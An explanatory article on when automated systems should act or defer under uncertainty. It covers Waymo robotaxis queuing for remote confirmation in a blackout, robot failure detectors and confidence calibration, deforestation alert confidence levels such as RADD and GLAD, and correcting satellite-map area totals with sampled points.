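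On an ordinary day, a company with 12 operators would keep cars waiting about three seconds on average, according to a standard queueing formula, if requests arrive independently and at random. In the power cut, those 12 operators could still answer only 720 questions an hour. The queue would eventually stop growing, because waiting cars don't ask further questions. Each car would then wait about 76 minutes for every six minutes of driving, and about 930 of the 1,000 cars would be standing still at any moment.

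Data from ordinary days would not reveal this. If cars sent requests independently, the total would usually stay within about 45 of its average of 500 an hour, and even 600 would be extremely rare. But a power cut could cause every car to send a request at the same time. Robotaxi operators should therefore plan for events that affect the whole fleet, such as blackouts, floods and earthquakes, and test how many requests each would produce.

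Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In the example, 12 operators can support only about 70 moving cars if each car asks for help every six minutes, so taking half the fleet off the road would not be nearly enough. The company would have to act early, while most cars could still reach a place to park.

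The order in which operators answer matters too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular cars first. Speculating about Waymo, he suggests that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told the city that it has since created a system for prioritising problems.

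Smith also asks what a car does while it waits for a person to answer. A car that pulls over can wait for an hour without much harm, but one that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance within minutes. If a blackout also takes down the mobile network, the answer may never come. A deferral gate for a driverless car therefore needs a safe fallback that does not depend on a person.

### The price of asking less

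Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It is giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". A blackout affects many cars at once, so one message about it can replace hundreds of separate confirmation requests. Better information could let the cars request confirmation less often without making more mistakes. Only raising the level of uncertainty at which they request it would reduce delays but lead to more wrong decisions.

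When the queue for reviews is long, some increase in wrong decisions can be worth accepting. Under the deferral rule, the car should request a review when its chance of being wrong is above a limit, and that limit rises with the wait. Suppose that a wrong crossing is 10,000 times as bad as stopping for one minute. If an answer takes one minute, the limit is 0.01%. If waiting and answering take 77 minutes, and each minute is equally bad, the limit rises to 0.77%. The car should then cross in many cases where it would normally request a review. A fixed limit would either produce too many requests in a blackout or allow too many errors on an ordinary day.

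The right change depends on how often the remote workers' answers prevent a mistake, which Waymo did not report in its account of the blackout. If they correct one plan in 10,000, crossing 7,000 dark signals without confirmation would lead to about one extra mistake. If they correct one in 100, it would lead to about 70, on streets where many human drivers are also unsure who should go first. Waymo could measure this by having each car record, before the remote worker's answer arrives, what it would do without that answer.

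## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail and ask for help?

A household robot can fail because it misunderstands an instruction, or because it chooses the right plan and carries it out badly. When a language model picks the next step from a short written list, conformal prediction can help catch misunderstandings by showing whether more than one choice is plausible. Bad execution is harder to detect because there is no such list, and each movement changes what the robot sees next.

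### Which bowl?

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave a robot in an office kitchen instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
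2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a threshold, which it has set by conformal prediction on labelled scenarios.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the plastic bowl scores 50%, the metal bowl 35% and the other three options 5% each. With a threshold of 20%, both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use.

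With a target of 85%, the robot ended up with a correct plan in 87% of kitchen trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62%. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, asked for help in 81% of trials to reach the same 87%.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter threshold. If the set contains the right option 90% of the time at each of three steps, and the errors are independent, all three sets contain it only 73% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by its weakest step. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, the target was 75% and the robot's plans were correct in 76%, up from 41% without help. But the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials, which would overload a remote operator overseeing many robots.

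The guarantee covers the plan after any help and assumes the person answers correctly. It doesn't limit the error rate among the tasks the robot does without asking. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, so up to 39% of its unaided plans could have been wrong. The guarantee also assumes the robot can carry out what it plans. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, although 87% of the plans were correct.

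### Why an average hides the moment of doubt

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. For each number, it assigns softmax probabilities to 256 possible values and picks one, so software can calculate the entropy of every choice.

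Averaging these entropies over a whole run can hide a short period of high uncertainty. Suppose a successful run of 200 steps has a steady entropy of 0.7, and a failed run of the same length has an entropy of 0.5 except for ten consecutive steps at 3.0, while the gripper fumbles a cup. The failed run averages 0.625, so it looks more certain than the successful one. Scoring each run by its highest ten-step average instead gives the failed run 3.0 and the successful run 0.7.

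*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. It also gave more weight to entropy when the robot's movements kept changing direction, and tuned a weight for each of the seven numbers. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Tasks | Average over the run | Highest 70-step window | Window with both weightings |
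|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Different objects | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Different goals | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Long tasks | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

On long tasks, averaging uncertainty over all steps predicted failure no better than chance. Using only the most uncertain step did even worse, because successful runs also have brief, harmless spikes in uncertainty. The best time windows for measuring uncertainty lasted a few seconds, about as long as one grasp or lift.

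### Detectors that learn from failures

The probabilities of individual movements may not reveal a failure that can be detected elsewhere in the model. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to give a failure score at every step from the features in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into a movement. The training data are recordings of successful and failed runs, labelled only with the outcome of each run, not the moment when it went wrong. In one version, each step adds between 0 and 1 to a running total, and training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones.

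Failed runs from different tasks tended to have similar features, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks. On simulated tasks outside its training data, SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. For OpenVLA alone, it reached 0.73, while no measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.54. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per decision, whereas methods that compare ten sampled movements made the robot models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

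SAFE sets its alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. With a 10% setting, at most 10% of new successful runs of the same kind should trigger an alarm at any point during the run. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

### Detectors that need no failures

Recording failures can be expensive or dangerous, so some methods use only successful runs to set their thresholds. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for models that use flow matching. These models turn random numbers into a movement through a series of small changes, ten in this study. Different random numbers can produce different movements simply because there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so a wide spread of movements doesn't necessarily mean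 the model is uncertain.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same data in different orders. They gave both copies the same half-formed movement and measured how much their next small changes to it differed. If both copies have learned several good grasps, they should agree on how to continue towards any one of them, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, as in a deep ensemble.

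On simulated tasks with altered layouts and camera angles, the method had a balanced accuracy of 79%. Across all the tests, it raised no false alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with only 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked for unfamiliar images. Those detectors did worse because a robot can often succeed in an unfamiliar scene.

A robot can also use uncertainty without asking for help. *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) generates several candidate movements and carries out the one with the lowest predicted uncertainty. A separate monitor warns if the robot's state departs from those seen in safe behaviour.

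### Is the robot's confidence a real probability?

To use the cost rule for deferral, a robot needs an accurate probability of failure. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether four models provide one. Before the first movement of each simulated trial, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the model's chosen tokens and treated the average as the model's confidence that the task would succeed.

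OpenVLA's calibration error was 6 percentage points on tasks with different objects, where it succeeded 88% of the time, and 38 points on long tasks, where it succeeded 53% of the time. Another model, UniVLA, had an error of 16 points on spatial tasks even though it succeeded 97% of the time, so it must have been mostly underconfident.

Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections, one of which was a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example "grasp the black bowl" instead of "pick up the black bowl". The robot still follows the original instruction but reports the average confidence over the 20 versions. This reduced OpenVLA's error from 8.8 to 5.3 points on spatial tasks and from 15.1 to 11.6 on tasks with different goals. The gains for the other models were small, and one model's error rose slightly.

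The second correction, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate S-shaped curve for each of the seven numbers before averaging:

corrected confidence = average over the seven numbers of σ(*a* × probability + *b*),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and each number has its own *a* and *b*. Separate curves help because the calibration error of one number could be twice that of another. In some cases, they reduced the overall error by almost 20%.

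Better calibration did not make the confidence much more useful for deciding which trials to stop. OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of the spatial trials, so a constant confidence of 82.8%, which cannot distinguish successes from failures, would have a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. Lower scores are better, and OpenVLA's own confidence scored 0.150 and the prompt ensemble 0.145. On the other two sets of tasks, the ensemble did about as well as a constant set to that set's success rate, or worse.

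A robot's confidence can be more informative after it has started a task. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, when its confidence also differed most between successful and failed trials. Calibration then got worse, because a robot that has knocked over a bottle can still be very confident about its next movement. A robot could therefore start moving and stop for low confidence only when its gripper is close to something fragile. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this rule with a few examples, including one in which it would have interrupted a successful attempt.

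### What detectors have done on real robots

SAFE tested its failure detector on a Franka robot arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. On average, the detector ranked failures above successes more reliably than any alternative. But half of these runs were failures by design. If only one run in ten fails, and a detector catches 80% of failures but also raises alarms in 20% of successes, more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

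Römer and colleagues used three real tasks, such as putting a toy brick in a drawer, and added unfamiliar objects to the background. Balanced accuracy was 73% with two copies of the model, which added 89 milliseconds of computation per decision, and 78% with four, which added 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to one model's weights instead of training a second copy gave 68% and took 29 milliseconds.

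*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the clearest figures on timing. On a task with a stove, a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt. That lead is useful if the robot can stop quickly, but the operator may have waited until after the failure began. With only eight successes, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. On a task with two cups, a monitor caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. For each task, these results come from the best of several monitors.

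### When thresholds do not transfer

An alarm threshold is reliable only for runs like those used to set it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built their own version of SAFE and set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs. On held-out tasks, the false alarm rate averaged 26.5%. The detector still generally scored failed runs above successful ones, so the problem was the threshold, as with the chest X-ray networks at new hospitals.

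Camera frames from one run are not independent, so a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand runs. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Real steps resemble their neighbours, so the figure would be lower, but the per-step rate alone doesn't determine it. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this problem but requires many runs. With ten successful runs of a task, the number Römer and colleagues used on their real robot, calibration can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

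Runs also differ in speed. At step 100, one robot may be closing a drawer while another is still reaching for the handle, so a threshold that changes with time can be applied to the wrong stage of the task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses constant thresholds for this reason. It combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

Run length can make a detector look better than it is. All 262 failures in the RESCUE simulations ended at the time limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The count is useless as a warning because it identifies a failure only when time is nearly up. When only the early part of each run was used, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64. The sliding-window results may have a similar bias, since a longer run has more windows in which a spike can occur. This is unlikely to explain all of the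 gain, because scoring each run by its most uncertain step should benefit in the same way, but it did worse than using the average.

### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested whether a robot could still succeed after an alarm. They returned the simulator to saved moments in each run and tried different responses. In 14 of 66 failed runs by a version of OpenVLA, there was a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. With a scripted response, in which the robot paused, put down anything it was holding, backed away and tried again, the number rose to 33. But for a deliberately weakened version of the model, the same script reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failed runs.

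A robot in a simulator can always stop and start again, but the researchers counted each reset as equivalent to ten times the duration of a typical successful run. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so an early alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted, equivalent to about 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.3 resets, because it requires a reset and makes the robot repeat a task it would have completed.

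Of 1,000 runs, 137 would fail. A detector that stopped them all immediately would save about 31 resets, but 24 false alarms, or 2.8% of the 863 successful runs, would cancel that saving. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped moving for too long, caught 88% of the failures, but late. False alarms in only 1.0% of successful runs would cancel its saving, and it raised them in 7.3%. On the two main sets of tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening, even with the scripted response, which was much less demanding than a reset.

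This result depends on failures doing little harm. In the simulations, a failed robot only wasted time. Suppose that each failure also caused damage equivalent to five resets, and that an immediate stop always prevented it. By the same calculation, a detector that caught every failure would be worth using even with false alarms in up to about 40% of successful runs. Alarms are also more useful when failures are common. For a weakened model that failed in 34% of runs, the version of SAFE did give a net benefit in some tests.

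The fallback must also be safe in the real world. A robot can usually stop safely with an empty gripper above a table, but stopping while it holds a pan over a hot stove could make things worse. None of these simulations included damage or injury, so they can't show which response would be safest.

### A cheap question or a costly intervention

The right kind of help depends on why the robot is unsure. A person can tell a robot which bin a cup belongs in within seconds, but words won't help a robot that can't fit a peg into a hole. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that chooses which kind of help the robot needs. The robot's control model proposes ten possible movements, and a second model predicts what the camera would show after each one. A vision-language model then describes these outcomes in words and scores how well each one fits the instruction.

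Conformal prediction then keeps a set of options, which may include "none of the above". If the set contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes control of the arm, and the robot later learns from the correction.

The scores can mislead when an instruction is vague. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A language model may approve them with high confidence because most people are right-handed. Yuan and colleagues make the model list the possible intentions, estimate the probability of each, and score the options separately for each intention. The probability that the user is left-handed then adds to the score for "none of the above".

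They tested the system on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a table leg into one of two holes. With vague instructions, it succeeded in 65% of the cup trials, compared with 50% for an earlier system that never asked. After learning from people's corrections, it reached 80%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the first gain is a difference of three trials and could be due to chance.

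In the cup task, people had to intervene in about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched the robot and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several control models triggered the request. In the insertion task, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively. Each question counts as one step in these figures, although answering one may take longer than a moment of steering.

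The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the second model predicts that a movement will slide the table leg into the hole when it will actually jam the leg, the set may contain only that movement, in which case the robot will carry it out without asking for help.

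## How sure must a satellite alert be before someone acts on it?

A forest agency that receives a deforestation alert can wait for another satellite image before it sends anyone. Waiting makes the alert more certain, but it also gives loggers time to clear more trees or leave. Alert systems therefore publish early detections with a confidence label, and users decide how much confidence they need before acting.

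### How RADD adds up the evidence

RADD (Radar for Detecting Deforestation) monitors humid tropical forest in 50 countries. It uses the European Sentinel-1 satellites, whose radar signals pass through clouds and which cover most places every 6 to 12 days. Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues (2021), in *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1*, describe how it works. For each 10-metre pixel, two years of earlier images show how strongly the undisturbed forest reflects radar and how much this varies. The software compares each new reading with that record and calculates a probability that the pixel is no longer forest. It then applies three limits:

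1. If a single pass gives a probability above 75%, the software starts to track the pixel.
2. If the probability from all passes so far exceeds 85%, it publishes a low-confidence alert.
3. If that probability exceeds 97.5% within 90 days, the alert becomes high-confidence.

The university that runs the system still gives the limits of 85% and 97.5% in Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert*.

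The updating follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, where 80% is 4 to 1. If the passes are independent and the starting odds are even,

new odds = old odds × odds implied by the new pass alone.

Suppose that three passes, each taken alone, imply probabilities of 80%, 80% and 90%.

| Pass | This pass alone | Combined odds | Combined probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 80% | none |
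| 2 | 80% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% | low confidence |
| 3 | 90% | 16 × 9 = 144 | 99.3% | high confidence |

With a pass every 12 days, the alert appears 12 days after the first sign of a clearing and becomes high-confidence after 24 days. RADD dates the alert to the first pass, so the date on the map is 12 days before anyone could have seen the alert. If the third pass had implied only a 10% probability of clearing, the combined probability would have dropped to 64%.

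A 50% starting probability is too high, because clearing is rare. Of the four areas that Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues studied in *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon*, the one with the most deforestation lost 0.36% of its surface in 2020. With 0.36% as the starting probability, the same three passes raise the probability of clearing to only 34%. The 85% and 97.5% limits are therefore best treated as limits on a score, and the only way to find out how often the alerts are right is to compare them with other images.

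### When every pass repeats the same mistake

Multiplying the odds assumes that errors on different passes are independent. But Sentinel-1's radar is sensitive to moisture, so a swamp that stays flooded can look cleared on many passes. Suppose 5% of the uncleared pixels in a swamp are flooded all season and look cleared every time. Then agreeing passes can multiply the odds of a clearing by at most 20, however many there are. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 95%, which is below the limit for high confidence. The formula for independent passes would instead give a probability approaching 100%. Navigation filters become overconfident for the same reason when they average readings that share an error.

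Reiche and colleagues checked 500 points inside confirmed alerts and found 12 false ones. Seven were in swamp or savannah that the map had wrongly marked as forest, and two were in swamp forest with seasonal flooding. Wageningen University says it has since improved detection in swamp forests, but it still warns of false alerts there.

RADD's confirmation times also suggest that successive satellite passes don't provide fully independent evidence. Where satellites passed every 12 days, 62% of the alerts that were eventually confirmed reached high confidence within 24 days, and 88% within 48 days. If passes were independent, alerts in areas with a pass every six days should have taken about half as long, with roughly 88% reaching high confidence within 24 days, but only 66% did. The areas may differ in other ways, but readings taken a few days apart probably contain much of the same evidence,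 such as the effect of wet soil after a storm.

### How often the labels are right

In four sample areas, 62% of RADD's low-confidence alerts later became high-confidence. The standard error was 28 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 85% or well below half. An alert that never becomes high-confidence may still be correct. After selective logging, in which crews remove only some of the trees, the canopy can close within one or two months, before enough satellite passes have recorded the gap.

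High-confidence alerts did much better: 488 of the 500 points, or 97.6%, were counted as correct. But this count includes 24 ambiguous points at the edges of clearings and 46 clearings that dated from before 2019, when the alerts began, so at most 88% of the points marked a new clearing. An inspector sent to one of the 46 older clearings would probably have found nobody still clearing trees. According to Wageningen University, older clearings that the original forest map missed affect only alerts from the system's first months in each region.

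Rangers can use these figures to judge roughly whether to wait for a high-confidence label. If 62 of every 100 low-confidence alerts are real, rangers who visit all 100 at once make 38 wasted trips. Rangers who wait make almost none, but reach the 62 clearings a few weeks later. Going at once is worthwhile if arriving earlier saves more than about 0.6 of the cost of a trip per real clearing (38/62). If 85 of the 100 were real, it would need to save only about 0.18 (15/85).

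A short motorbike ride to an active logging site could easily pass this test, while a helicopter operation with armed police might not. A team with more alerts than patrols also has to compare each visit with going to a site where the alert is more certain. Looking at a recent high-resolution image is a cheaper first step, if clouds don't hide the site.

### Three systems, three meanings of "high"

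Many people see RADD alerts on Global Forest Watch, a free mapping platform renamed Global Nature Watch in July 2026. Global Forest Watch (2026) promised that alerts would continue unchanged. The platform combines RADD with alerts from optical satellites, which can't image the ground through clouds. Of these optical alerts, GLAD-L uses Landsat images with 30-metre pixels, while GLAD-S2 uses Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels and covers primary rainforest in South America.

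The documentation, Global Forest Watch's *Integrated deforestation alerts* (2021), defines the levels as follows:

- **Low confidence:** one system has detected a possible loss.
- **High confidence:** later images from the same system support it.
- **Highest confidence:** at least two systems have detected a loss in the same pixel.

Each system defines "high" confidence differently. RADD requires a calculated probability above 97.5%. GLAD-L requires a second detection within the next four cloud-free images, and GLAD-S2 within the next three. Both GLAD systems delete alerts that are still unconfirmed after 180 days, while RADD deletes them after 90.

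In January 2026, Global Forest Watch added a fourth alert system, DIST-ALERT, which covers all vegetation worldwide. It bases confidence on a count of unusual observations instead of a calculated probability. An alert has low confidence after two or three such observations and high confidence after four or more, according to the platform's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*.

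Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally?*, write that the highest confidence level effectively eliminates false alerts because systems with different data and methods rarely make the same error. That is convincing when radar and optical images agree, since a flooded swamp can mislead radar and a cloud shadow can mislead optical sensors. It is less convincing for the new system, DIST-ALERT, which uses Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, as the GLAD systems do. One bad image could therefore produce two alerts and result in the highest confidence level. The study behind the claim tested the combined alerts before they included DIST-ALERT.

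Combining the systems also saves time. Berger and colleagues report that in the Amazon basin in 2021, the combined layer showed forest loss nine days earlier on average than any single system. However, accepting an alert from any system also means accepting the false alerts of all of them.

### What caution costs

Doblas Prieto and colleagues measured this trade-off in their four Amazon areas, using alerts from 2020. They compared several systems at the same test points, 443 of which had been cleared. One was a radar system from Brazil's space research institute, INPE, which they tested at two settings. INPE had designed the cautious setting for field teams, and it ignored clearings smaller than 1 hectare. The looser setting included clearings as small as 0.1 hectares.

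| Alerts accepted | Cleared points found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| INPE radar, cautious | 220 (50%) | 0 |
| INPE radar, looser | 400 (90%) | 7 |
| RADD | 408 (92%) | 7 |
| GLAD-S2 | 376 (85%) | 0 |
| RADD or GLAD-S2 | 428 (97%) | 7 |
| both RADD and GLAD-S2 | 356 (80%) | 0 |

The last row follows from the three above it, since 408 + 376 − 428 = 356. INPE's cautious settings avoided seven false alerts but missed 180 cleared points that the looser settings found, or about 26 for each false alert avoided. Requiring RADD and GLAD-S2 to agree, instead of accepting either, also avoided seven false alerts but missed 72 cleared points, or about ten for each false alert avoided. Requiring agreement therefore makes sense only if a wasted trip is more than about ten times as bad as a missed clearing.

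GLAD-S2's perfect record is limited evidence of its accuracy because of how the researchers chose their test points. They drew them from areas that three radar systems had marked as cleared, from a 200-metre zone around those areas, and from the remaining forest. A false GLAD-S2 alert far from any radar alert would almost never have been sampled. The absence of false alerts where GLAD-S2 and RADD agreed is better evidence, because any false alert they shared would also have been on RADD's map, which the researchers sampled.

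Neither radar nor optical satellites are always faster. RADD, which uses radar, confirmed clearings 41 days before the optical system GLAD-S2 on the very cloudy border of French Guiana and Suriname, but 32 days after it in Calha Norte, in northern Brazil. Felled trees left on the ground can reflect radar much as standing forest does, so a radar system may detect a clearing only after someone burns or removes the wood.

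The researchers estimated these delays by assuming that GLAD-S2 needs four cloud-free images to confirm an alert. The platform's published rule requires only a second detection within those four images, so radar's lead may be smaller than estimated.

### Who acts, and on which alerts

Brazil relies on people to check the alerts it uses for enforcement. In its DETER system, INPE's analysts outline disturbed areas by eye on satellite images. Rocha, Gomes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Alerts* that INPE keeps false alarms very low to avoid unsuccessful operations against illegal clearing. INPE audits each alert within ten days and then publishes it, while automated systems can take up to 150 days to confirm one. Human checking can be faster than waiting for more satellite passes, but it requires a trained team that covers the whole Brazilian Amazon every five days.

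Rocha and colleagues found that the automated systems produced results similar to DETER's for clear-cut areas, but not for selective logging. DETER's analysts outlined the whole logged area, while the automated systems marked small, scattered gaps on many dates over five years. Agencies often ignore alerts below a minimum area, so they may never inspect a site marked this way, even if every gap has a high-confidence label. Grouping nearby alerts into one event would help more than raising the confidence of each. Most of the researchers work at INPE, which runs DETER. Their comparison relies on maps and selected examples, so it doesn't give an error rate for either approach.

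Park rangers can receive the platform's alerts through EarthRanger, software for managing protected areas. EarthRanger's setup guide, *Global Nature Watch (GNW)*, describes how a manager can choose the lowest confidence level to receive. The software looks back at most 30 days, and it dates each alert by its first detection rather than by when it reached the chosen level. A manager who accepts only the highest level will therefore never receive an alert that was first detected on March 1 and reached that level in April.

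In the Congo Basin, where the satellite passes every 12 days, RADD can confirm an alert on day 24 or day 36, but not on day 30. About 38% of the alerts it eventually confirms take longer than 24 days, so a manager who asks only for high-confidence alerts could miss more than a third of them unless another system confirms them sooner. The guide suggests choosing "high" instead of "highest" where confirmation is slow, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

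Choosing "low" avoids that problem, but the connection only creates events in EarthRanger and does not update them. A ranger may therefore still see a low-confidence event after later satellite passes have confirmed the alert or the platform has deleted it. A better design would send the first alert at once and then send each change to its label.

There is less evidence about how certain people need to be before they act. Nusantara Atlas, a platform that combines GLAD and RADD alerts, describes a 2022 case in which a surge of alerts in a wildlife sanctuary with many orangutans led conservation groups to send people to the site. It says the situation is now contained but doesn't give the alerts' confidence level.

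A prosecutor needs more than a high-confidence label, because the label concerns whether trees disappeared, not whether a person removed them or had a permit. Suppose 97% of a set of alerts show real losses, people caused 90% of those losses, and 70% of the human clearings were illegal. Only about 61% of the alerts would then point to an offence. The platform has begun to publish likely causes for alerts in the tropics, which can help establish whether a person removed the trees. Prosecutors also need permits and land records to establish whether the clearing was legal.

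### Have alerts reduced clearing?

The best evidence comes from a study of 22 tropical countries between 2011 and 2018, led by the economist Fanny Moffette. Hamilton (2021), in *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa*, reports that the availability of GLAD alerts alone made no difference. Deforestation fell by 18% where organisations in African countries had subscribed to alerts for particular areas. The researchers valued the avoided carbon emissions at $149 million to $696 million.

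Subscriptions had no such effect in South America or Asia. Moffette suggests that the new alerts added less in countries such as Peru and Indonesia because they already had monitoring systems, and that political unrest in Colombia and Venezuela may also have contributed. Organisations that choose to subscribe may be increasing their patrols anyway, which could explain some of the effect in Africa. The study measured subscriptions, not responses to individual alerts, so it can't show whether subscribers would have done better by acting earlier or by waiting for confirmation.

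In Brazil, INPE launched its DETER alerts in 2004, as the government began a wider plan against deforestation. *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* reports that during the plan's first phase, the annual number of notices for illegal clearing rose by 36%, the average fine tripled, and average annual deforestation was 18% lower than in 2000–2003. Annual deforestation fell from 27,772 km² in 2004 to 4,571 km² in 2012, according to Doblas Prieto and colleagues. But the government also gave its enforcement agencies more money, staff and training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the alerts.

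### Fires, floods and methane leaks

Satellite fire alerts use similar labels. NASA's VIIRS instruments detect fires by their heat, and each detection is classed as low, nominal or high confidence. A weak heat signal or possible sun glint can put a daytime detection in the low class. The class is a quality flag, so "high" does not mean that a fixed share of the detections are real fires. For the fire crews and rangers who act on these alerts, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary phone call or trip, while a missed fire can spread out of control before the next satellite pass. It therefore makes sense to check even low-confidence detections near homes in dry weather.

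The European Union's Copernicus programme maps floods worldwide with the same Sentinel-1 radar that RADD uses. Three algorithms classify each pixel, and the map normally follows the majority. A separate layer gives the uncertainty as a value from 0 to 100, averaged over the algorithms. The average combines probabilities with a score from fuzzy logic, so a value of 80 need not mean that 80% of such pixels are flooded. Emergency planners and relief agencies use the maps, so a false alarm can send boats to the wrong district and a miss can leave people stranded.

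The United Nations runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which notifies governments and companies of methane plumes found by software in satellite images. Before a notification goes out, expert analysts check the plume and use their judgement rather than a probability threshold. They can check each one because plumes large enough to see from space are few compared with forest alerts. The company then has to find and repair the leak, so a false alarm wastes an inspection and may make the company slower to respond next time. A missed plume can let a large leak continue for months.

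## How do errors in a satellite map change an area total or a payment?

A ranger can act on individual alerts, each with its own confidence label, but a government that reports its deforestation or sells carbon credits for reducing it needs a total for a whole region, with an error range.

The simplest way to get a total is to count the pixels the map marks as cleared. The count is right only if the cleared area the map misses equals the area it wrongly marks as cleared. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, show this with a crop map of Iowa in which maize covers 35% of the area. They treated that map as the truth and made a worse copy by relabelling a random 40% of the pixels as "not maize". Most of those pixels were not maize anyway, so the copy was still 86% accurate. But all its errors were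 maize pixels labelled as "not maize", so counting the remaining maize pixels gave an area of 21% instead of 35%.

### Correcting the count with checked points

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of points and use them to correct the map. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, recommend drawing a separate sample from each map class. Analysts label each point from better evidence, such as high-resolution images. For every map class, they then multiply its share of the map, *W*, by the share of its points that are truly cleared, *p*, and add the results:

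estimated share cleared = sum over map classes of *W* × *p*

standard error = √(sum over map classes of *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of points checked in the class.

Suppose a map of 1,000,000 ha marks 10% as cleared, and analysts check 1,000 points.

| Map class | Share of the map | Points checked | Truly cleared | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 10% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 8.0% |
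| Not cleared | 90% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 4.5% |

The estimated cleared area is 125,000 ha, or 12.5% of the mapped area, with a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 125,000 ha plus or minus about 14,700 ha, which excludes the map's figure of 100,000 ha. The map is 93.5% accurate overall, but it misses more than a third of the cleared land because 5% of the 900,000 ha it labels as uncleared, or 45,000 ha, was in fact cleared.

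Of the 1,000 checked points, 200 were cleared, but reporting 20% without weighting the points would be wrong because the analysts deliberately checked the small "cleared" class more densely. The points must also be chosen at random, because those next to roads are easier to visit but may have more clearing than the rest of the forest.

Although the map's own total is wrong, the map makes the estimate more precise. If the analysts had checked 1,000 random points without a map, the margin would have been about 20,500 ha. They would have needed almost twice as many points to match the precision of the stratified sample.

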